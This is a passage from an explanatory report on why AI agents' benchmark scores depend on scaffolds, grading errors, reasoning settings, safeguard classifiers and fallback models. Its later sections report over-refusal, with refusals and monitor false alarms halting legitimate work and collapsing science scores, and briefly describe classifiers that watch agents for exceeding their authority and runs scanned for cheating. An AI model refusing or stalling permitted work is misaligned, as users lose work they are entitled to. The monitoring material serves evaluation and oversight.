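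Scores also depend on how much work the scaffold takes over from the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues show an extreme case with ComtradeBench, their benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original scaffold, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. All seven models in one test then submitted the same data and got a perfect score for accuracy. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0. The test covered one task with five random variations, so the exact scores mean little, but it shows that the same change of scaffold can reduce one model's score to 0 without affecting another's.

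Because a scaffold's effect depends on the model, a study's choice of models can determine its result. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points to one model's score and takes 10 from another's. Testing only the first model would show that the scaffold helps, testing only the second would show that it hurts, and averaging the two would show no effect. Vats and Golev tested only two models, so they could easily have missed a model for which the scaffold matters more.

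Small samples make the disagreement look larger than it is. If an agent solves about half of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 14 points either way. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but the differences of 8 points on Terminal-Bench Pro and 27 points on tau-bench could still reflect effects of similar size.

### The same total from different tasks

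A model can get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Suppose it solves 6 of 10 tasks with each scaffold, but only 4 with both. Switching scaffolds then leaves the score unchanged but changes the outcome of 4 tasks: 2 that the model solves only with the first scaffold and 2 that it solves only with the second.

Hardy and colleagues looked for this pattern by splitting the variation in HAL's results into parts. For a single benchmark, their equation has the form

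logit P(success) = constant + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

The task × scaffold term captures how a scaffold makes particular tasks easier or harder across many models. A scaffold with a good browser, for example, might help on tasks that require research and distract the agent on others. The task × model term captures how particular tasks are easier or harder for a model across scaffolds. The analysis of all nine benchmarks gave an 84% probability that this variation was larger for scaffolds than for models, which is moderate evidence. Luck on a single attempt doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the equation estimates effects that recur across models and leaves the remaining variation in a separate term. But HAL rarely repeats a run with the same task, model and scaffold, so its data can't separate luck from effects specific to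 one combination.

A single scaffold can therefore understate what a model can do even if no other scaffold scores higher. In the example, the two scaffolds together solve 8 of the 10 tasks. An evaluator cannot simply report 80%, though, because a user would need to know which scaffold's answer to accept on each task. METR's composite agent, which combined the best result on each task, had the same problem.

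The scaffold can also change which model scores highest. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between model rankings under two different scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The intervals are wide because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds.

Adding more tasks does little to fix this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

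σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n),

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks no longer appears. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of at most 0.5, while four give up to 0.8. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

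Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, are much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A buyer who will use exactly the system on the leaderboard can therefore trust its rank more than someone who plans to put the same model in another scaffold can.

### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

A more capable model might compensate for a poor scaffold. The scores Guo and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified seem to support this. GPT-4o's scores spanned 15.6 points across scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4's spanned 7.5 across open-source scaffolds, and those in a row labelled "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" spanned 4.4.

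But that last row combines two models. According to the survey's notes, Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines, and 73.2% in SWE-agent with additional tools, a difference of 5.6 points. Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in OpenHands. In mini-SWE-agent, it scored 0.8 points lower with extended thinking (76.8%) and 3.2 points lower with medium reasoning (74.4%). Guo and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled experiment. Even in a controlled experiment, scaffolds would make less difference as scores approached 100%.

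The scaffold can still make a large difference to a recent model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from February 2026, scored 64.7% with the Terminus 2 scaffold, 74.6% with Mux and 78.4% with SageAgent. Each score is based on 445 attempts, so a difference of almost 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may come from speed, since Terminus 2 ran out of time in 20.7% of attempts and SageAgent in 12.1%. These are public leaderboard entries, and the people who submitted them may have used different prompts and settings. On ARC-AGI-3, the score of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, differed by 37 points between two scaffolds.

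Starace's results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Without the runs affected by the API fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on GAIA's easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may do well on easy tasks in almost any scaffold but still depend on the scaffold for tasks near its limit. The ComtradeBench test fits this explanation, because the task was easy for the models that did well without the scaffold's help. Starace compared models of different capability, not successive generations, so his evidence about change over time is indirect. If the explanation is right, the scaffold's effect will seem to disappear on older benchmarks as models improve, but it will show up again on new benchmarks that are hard for those models.

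### Models trained inside one scaffold

A model can also do better in one scaffold because its developers trained it in that scaffold. In *DCAS* (2026), Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan tested open models that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on records of coding agents at work. Most public collections of these records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. The table below shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that two of these models solved in four scaffolds, along with the scores of the models they were fine-tuned from.

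| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes poor transfer, because the fine-tuned models' scores vary by more points across scaffolds than the original models' scores do. But a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. As a share of its OpenHands score, the original Qwen3-32B loses more than the fine-tuned Nebius model when moved to mini-SWE-agent (72% versus 59%).

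Fine-tuning raised the Nebius model's score by 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so most of the gain didn't carry over to those two scaffolds. SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, but in OpenCode it scored 10 points lower than the model it was fine-tuned from. Thangarajah and colleagues took both fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from earlier reports and ran the other three scaffolds themselves, so some of the differences may come from how each group ran the tests.

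SWE-Lego failed in OpenCode because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. Two other models could not run in Claude Code until Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context length. An evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that these models were bad at coding.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models also learn a scaffold's planning habits, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by about 2 points, far less than the largest drops between scaffolds. Plans from stronger models helped much more, but those plans can contain the idea for the fix, so this result doesn't show that unfamiliar planning habits caused the drops. Even a model trained on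 records from several scaffolds scored 50.8% in Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

These experiments used open models with about 30 billion parameters, and larger models may adapt more easily. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that commercial developers could benefit from the same mechanism. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit the model, which outside evaluators cannot do with their own scaffolds. Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, but the HAL data cannot show whether training was the reason.

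## Do the scaffolds of commercial products score lower than evaluators' scaffolds?

A first-party scaffold is one that a model's developer builds and sells as a product, such as Claude Code or Codex. The developer can train the model to work in this scaffold, which should raise the model's score. But the scaffold also has to suit users who watch the agent, answer its questions and change their minds, and meeting those needs doesn't help on a benchmark.

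Commercial products' scaffolds are not generally weaker than evaluators' scaffolds. Researchers have compared these products, or their main features, with evaluators' scaffolds on three sets of tasks. On METR's time-horizon tasks, neither Claude Code nor Codex differed significantly from METR's own scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the evaluators' scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, two features that OpenAI uses in Codex greatly raised the scores of OpenAI's models. The researchers ran the agents from scripts, in their own test environments, with no user present, so these results are not deployed scores in the strict sense.

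### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

Some readers doubt METR's time horizons because METR measures them with its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into theirs. In February 2026, METR tested whether those companies' scaffolds would do better. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

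The scaffolds have a lot in common. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR adapted existing software that runs both products inside Inspect, adding messages about how many tokens the agent had left and retries for requests that timed out. METR then read the transcripts from tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also scanned all the runs for cheating and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

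METR used the bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data in the sample, to judge whether the time horizons differed. METR repeatedly drew new samples at random from the observed results, so that a result could appear more than once in a sample or not at all. For each sample, it recalculated both time horizons and recorded which was longer. If one scaffold is clearly better, it should have the longer time horizon in almost every sample. By the usual 5% standard, the difference is significant if this happens in at least 97.5% of the samples.

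Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but falls well short of statistical significance.

A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real. METR also made the test harder for the products by comparing each one with whichever of its own two scaffolds had worked better for the same model in preliminary measurements. Codex resembles ReAct, so its lower score may come from the extra model calls that Triframe uses to choose each action rather than from anything specific to commercial products.

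The token budget could also have lowered the products' scores, because Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct to do the same work. METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 up to 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR measured it again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

METR mentions two other reasons why the products might do better than its results suggest. First, it tested Codex with ordinary GPT-5 to keep the comparison with Triframe direct, but OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, another version of the model, may suit Codex better. METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. Second, METR describes its adaptations of both products as rough and expects small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, to help moderately.

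In earlier tests, METR also saw no major improvements over its own scaffolds when it used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, or Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concludes that the difference is probably not large for other recent models either. But the models it tested all date from 2025, and developers may have adapted newer ones more closely to their products.

### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

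On METR's tasks, one model did equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. The same model did much better in Claude Code than in another scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the results.

Opus 4.5 scored higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, a commercial product, than in two scaffolds from the HAL team at Princeton. The team first reported a score of 42.2% (19 of 45 tasks) in CORE-Agent, its specialist scaffold. The model scored 33.3% in the team's generalist scaffold, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini then sent the team a scaffold that uses Claude Code, and the team spent three days checking his results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the team published in December 2025, reports that the model scored 77.8% (35 of 45 tasks) in Claude Code with the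 original grading. HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, before any savings from caching.

Carlini also found errors in the grading. To allow for small variations between runs, the HAL team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. But if the code gave the same number each time, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. The team checked the model's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. It also removed one task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score in Claude Code to 95.5%, with two tasks still unsolved.

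Changing the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it from 78% to 95%. CORE-Agent's 42% was not corrected for any grading errors, so the scaffold may not explain the whole 53-point gap. Even if the grader had wrongly rejected CORE-Agent's answers on all eight tasks, its corrected score would be at most 27 of 44, or 61%, and Claude Code would still lead by about 34 points.

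The HAL team reports results for three other Claude models, all with the original grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, and only the difference for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be chance. If the two runs are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 17 to 54 points. The differences for the other models are eight, six and four tasks. In addition, the CORE-Agent runs for the two Sonnet models used high reasoning effort, while the leaderboard does not list the effort used in Claude Code.

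The HAL team is unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much, and neither of its two suggestions fits all the results. The first is that Anthropic tuned the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. If this were the main reason, however, Opus 4.5 might also have scored higher in Claude Code than in ReAct on METR's tasks. The second is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones. This would explain why Claude Code beat CORE-Agent but not ReAct, which has much simpler instructions. But HAL's generalist scaffold, which has no instructions specific to CORE-Bench, scored even lower than CORE-Agent.

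### How the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded the model's reasoning

The CORE-Agent scaffold limited Opus 4.5's performance, even though its designers wanted it to perform well. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI-3, deliberately chose a minimal scaffold for its benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what each action does, what the rules are and how to win. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it does not publish but has to send to the model providers' servers.

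A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not simply the percentage of games an agent wins. As Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, explain, it depends on how many actions the agent uses. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the score for that level is

min[(h/a)², 1.15].

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level scores 25% on that level, and an agent that never finishes it scores zero. Later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A low score can therefore mean that the agent got stuck or that it solved the levels inefficiently.

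OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The scores surprised OpenAI because the same model had completed commercial video games such as Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026, OpenAI traced the low scores largely to two features of the official scaffold.

The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out over ten moves that a red tile opens a door. On the next move, it still has a record of its actions and the brief notes it wrote with them, but not the reasoning that led to its conclusion, so it may have to work out the rule again. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and keeps it available in ChatGPT and Codex.

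The official scaffold also used rolling truncation, which drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. Each board is a 64-by-64 grid written as text, so it takes up at least 4,096 characters, and the history can hold at most 42 boards. Some actions trigger an animation that produces several boards, which fills the history faster. In a long game, the model could lose the observations from which it had learned the rules.

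OpenAI built its own version of the scaffold, which retained reasoning and used compaction instead of truncation. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. It did not publish a score for each setting alone, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

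The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3%, which is from the public games, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% on the semi-private games. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *VISTA*, from ARC Prize's published results, that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol with the two settings therefore scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on the public games.

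Han and colleagues also give a better idea of how much compaction contributes. They started from the official scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol and changed it step by step into their own scaffold, VISTA, which lets a model look back at every image from the game. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, with boards as text | 13.33 |
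| Boards as images | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| A stored copy of every image, with a tool for inspecting them | 94.10 |
| A tool for reading exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Continuous conversation and compaction together added 14 points. They might have added more if they had been introduced before the images, because the effect of each change depends on the changes already made. A board takes about 4,000 tokens as text but only about 300 as an image, so the images may have helped partly by leaving room for more of the game's history. When Han and colleagues gave the finished VISTA scaffold text boards instead of images, it performed comparably but used more than twice as many tokens.

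### GPT-6 Astra with and without its history

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness, the minimal scaffold, carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts longer conversations. The adapter is ARC Prize's own testing condition and uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer, although TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls it OpenAI's.

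| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

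Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level of effort, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, and it cost less with the adapter at every level. More effort generally raised the score in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much on every turn, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gaps of 36 to 80 points between the two scaffolds are too large and consistent to dismiss as noise.

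Retained reasoning does not seem to fully explain the adapter's effect. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. Keeping the game's history in a compacted conversation probably explains much of that gain.

The adapter also made the runs more efficient, so a developer who discards the history pays for more tokens and gets a less capable agent. Across the combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

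### Adding code and a complete record

Codex and Claude Code can also run programs, which neither of ARC Prize's scaffolds allows. To test what this adds, Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex with its usual tools and a limit of 500 actions per game, and it averaged 24.0% on the public games. According to OpenAI, the same model had scored 0.4% in the official scaffold. The two tests had different limits and probably different games, so the gap is not an exact measure of Codex's advantage. But it suggests that a product's scaffold is not necessarily weaker than an evaluator's.

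In Codex, GPT-5.5 still scored well below what it could achieve. Fox and colleagues' method, PRO-LONG, adds a log file to the ordinary product. After every action, software records the action, the resulting board, the score and a summary of the agent's plan. The agent can search this file or write a program to analyse it. With the log, GPT-5.5's average rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Adding the log to Claude Code also improved the results of Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. The three models gained between 15.7 and 21.0 points.

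In one game, the agent must guide two blocks through a maze at the same time. With the log, it wrote a simulation of the maze and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The log made little difference in games where the current board already showed most of what the agent needed.

Fox and colleagues then tested the agent with fewer tools to see which ones mattered. An agent that could only read the log scored 23.1%, and adding text search raised this to 27.2%. Adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. The complete log was of limited use until the agent could analyse it with code.

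The log also made compaction less harmful. When Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which Codex compacts the conversation from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, plain Codex did worse. The agent with the log scored 44.3%, slightly more than before, though the difference could be due to chance. An agent with a complete log can look up whatever a summary leaves out. Similarly, halving VISTA's context limit from 200,000 tokens to 100,000 lowered its score by only 0.4 points.

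Several scaffolds have since reached or approached 100% on the public games. VISTA runs through the commercial products. Han and colleagues added their image memory and inspection tools, then scored 100 with Opus 5 in Claude Code and 99 with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Fable 5 with PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for its production software, using a log modelled on PRO-LONG.

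NVIDIA scored 100% with Opus 5 in its own agent, AVO, which completed all 183 levels. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a separate supervisor redirects the agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from the semi-private games, and the official score for Opus 5 on the public games was 40.7%. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting, and it says the result is not a controlled experiment and does not directly measure what AVO contributes.

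These near-perfect scores may overstate how well the same agents would do on unfamiliar games. The games were public when the researchers designed their scaffolds, and Han and colleagues cannot rule out that the games were in the models' training data. Astra's 99.9% is less likely to be inflated in this way because it comes from games that ARC Prize has not published. ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG and described the programs Astra wrote, but did not report a score.

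### A minimal scaffold or the settings of a product?

ARC Prize's testing policy leaves out tools such as code execution by default, for three reasons. ARC Prize argues that a common, minimal interface makes the comparison between models fair. If every developer could choose its own settings, a higher score might reflect better software around the model instead of a better model. ARC Prize also wants to test models under conditions similar to those of its human participants, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad. And it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down.

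OpenAI replies that a common interface can still affect models differently. When a scaffold discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more performance than a model that never had access to it. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its products, which it says best match real use.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because the new settings tripled its model's score and its post advises developers to use its newer programming interface, which it sells. But ARC Prize has since tested the same kind of settings and found an even larger difference with Astra, so OpenAI is no longer the only source of evidence for the effect. OpenAI's interest matters more in judging its recommendation to use each developer's preferred settings, because doing so would make it harder to tell whether the model or the software was responsible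 for a score.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, agreed with part of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he distinguishes scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He accepts the general settings, even if they put some providers at a disadvantage, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction meet this standard. VISTA and PRO-LONG are harder to classify because their designers tested them on ARC-AGI-3 but also used them successfully on other games.

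The minimal scaffold is useful for measuring how well a model performs when it has to keep its own notes. It is a poor guide to what people can do with the same model in Codex, which already retains reasoning and compacts the conversation. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to that, although it lacks Codex's ability to run code.

### Which products fall short

The first-party coding agents in these tests generally did as well as evaluators' scaffolds or better, with narrow exceptions. Codex may be somewhat weaker than Triframe on METR's tasks, CORE-Agent may suit Opus 4.1 better than Claude Code does, and Codex and Claude Code both did worse on ARC-AGI-3 without PRO-LONG's log than with it.

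Products that other companies build on the same models may be more likely to fall short. A company that uses OpenAI's older programming interface, or does not send the model's reasoning back to it, could run into the same problems as the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. The HAL team points out that such companies also have to keep changing their scaffolds as models change. This disadvantage is plausible, but none of these studies compared a third-party commercial product with an evaluator's scaffold.

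Even a good first-party scaffold can work poorly unattended, because its designers expect a user to be present. METR found that GPT-5 in Codex often finished by writing a short report and offering to do more, such as saving its changes to the project's version history, but there was no user to accept. METR suspects that the model did not detect that it was in an automated test, and that the lack of a reply may have put it in a situation unlike those in its training.

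Codex's turn ends when it sends a message without a tool call. In ordinary use, ending a turn with an offer to do more does little harm, because the user can say yes. But if the agent stops halfway through an unattended task to ask which of two approaches the user prefers, it may never finish the work.

Claude Code's to-do lists can cause a different problem. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution was not very good, but submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may be too eager to tick items off a list and too reluctant to reopen them. A programmer watching the run might have noticed the weak plan earlier and told the agent to start again.

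A person might also have prevented a mistake that Opus 4.5 made several times in Claude Code. One task allowed a limited number of queries to an unknown function. The model wrote a script that used up most of the queries without printing the results, so it got no information from them. METR does not say whether Opus 4.5 also made this mistake in ReAct, so Claude Code may not be the cause.

CORE-Bench Hard was also an unattended test, and Claude Code did very well on it. Its task instructions specify which results to find, so an agent has less need of a user, and the HAL team had excluded papers whose code took 45 minutes or more to run. On longer and more open tasks, instructions to keep going without asking might raise a product's benchmark score, but they could also make the product worse for a programmer who would rather answer a question than discover an hour later that the agent had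 guessed wrong.

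## What do providers hold back from the models they sell?

First-party scaffolds generally match evaluators' scaffolds, so a product that falls well short of its model's ceiling score probably does so for other reasons. Providers filter requests, set a moderate reasoning effort by default, leave some features switched off, and reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted. OpenAI notes in its launch post *GPT-6 Astra* that the scores it reports are the highest at any reasoning effort. It ran its models in its research environment or through its developer API, and it warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because ChatGPT uses different prompts and tools. For most tasks the difference may well be slight, but in biology and cybersecurity it can be very large.

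### Refusals and fallback

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters, called safeguard classifiers, to detect dangerous requests or outputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Other classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all customer use of Astra with tools.

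A false alarm disrupts work more in some products than in others. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the work continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this can happen to legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An unattended benchmark run through the API could therefore leave tasks unfinished that a person using Codex would complete.

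Some products use fallback, which passes a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. Suppose that safeguards flag a share q of a benchmark's tasks. If the original model would solve a fraction m of those tasks and the fallback model solves a fraction f, the safeguards lower the overall score by

q(m − f).

If the product refuses flagged tasks instead of sending them to a fallback model, f is zero. For example, say the safeguards flag 10% of tasks, and the original model would solve 60% of those while the fallback model would solve 40%. The score then drops by 2 points with fallback and 6 points with refusals.

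Evaluators have scored Claude Fable 5 both ways. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's classifiers screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered the flagged prompts. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had enabled fallback.

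Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published Fable 5's scores both with fallback to Opus 4.8 and with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score on its index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5 refused them, so the classifiers flagged at least that share.

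Even the higher score may understate the model's capability, because a weaker model answered the flagged questions. Outside evaluators could not test Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

The effect was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The tasks involving Opus 4.8 do not seem to have been harder, because GPT-5.5 in Codex scored about the same on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone (23.8%) as on the whole benchmark (24.0%). Much of the difference is therefore probably due to the fallback model being weaker.

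Fable 5's pass rate on the whole benchmark was 22.0%, less than one percentage point below its rate on the tasks it handled alone. The article gives a refusal rate of about 35%, but the three pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 was involved in only about 15% of tasks, so the refusal rate and the pass rates may come from different counts.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models on ten benchmarks, includes fallback answers in its scores. It labels its entry for Claude Opus 5.5 "max with fallback", which means that the model ran at its highest reasoning effort and that another model could answer requests that the safeguards flagged. The score is therefore for a system that can use two models, at a setting that many customers may not use.

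For Fable 5, Artificial Analysis recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reports it in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because tasks and sessions are different units and most users probably ask fewer science questions than the benchmarks include. On Humanity's Last Exam, fallback occurred in 9% of tasks and the score was 53%, so Fable 5 could have scored at most 62% without it. Opus 5.5's fallback rate may be different. The Decoder reports that rerouted requests still count toward the customer's bill.

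According to the business site Under30CEO, the research firm SemiAnalysis found a similar effect in GDPx, its benchmark of long professional tasks, where classifiers lowered some models' scores in cyber, biology and alignment. Vals AI's results make this plausible for cyber and biology, where Fable 5 refused nearly every question. It is also plausible for alignment, because a test of whether a model will misbehave can look like a request to misbehave. But the article doesn't name the models or give scores with and without classifiers, so the size of the effect is unclear.

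### Effort, memory and usage limits

Customers who use the default settings may also get worse results than the published score. Claude Opus 5 has five levels of reasoning effort: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the default is high, two levels below the max setting shown on many leaderboards. More reasoning usually takes longer and costs more. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $2.03 per task to run Opus 5 at max on its main index, but Opus 5 tied for first place on its coding agent index at xhigh.

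An evaluator's limits are sometimes tighter than the product's. On a version of ExploitBench that uses recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns. OpenAI says customers using the highest effort would not face this limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. TNW instead attributes the 11.5% to a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol. If TNW is right, the lower score may be closer to what customers can get.

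Providers may also leave a useful feature off at first. With Astra, OpenAI gave Codex the ability to keep notes when its context window fills and to search earlier parts of the conversation, similar to the searchable log that improved GPT-5.5's results on ARC-AGI-3. At launch, users had to enable the feature in a configuration file, so many probably worked without it. OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

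One model name can cover more than one version. According to OpenAI's launch post, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the version in Codex and the API, and OpenAI's comparisons use the Codex and API version.

Access to a model also depends on the customer's plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that users of ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest paid plan would not get Astra. Enterprise customers could use it only after an administrator enabled it. OpenAI offered another version, Astra Pro, only on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

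Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscriptions for its first two weeks, but the model used up the allowance twice as fast as an Opus model. After the two weeks, users had to buy credits to use it, and Anthropic said it would restore subscription access once it had enough capacity. A usage allowance limits an agent much as a token budget does in a test, so a customer may use up the allowance before the agent finishes a long task.

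### Access programmes

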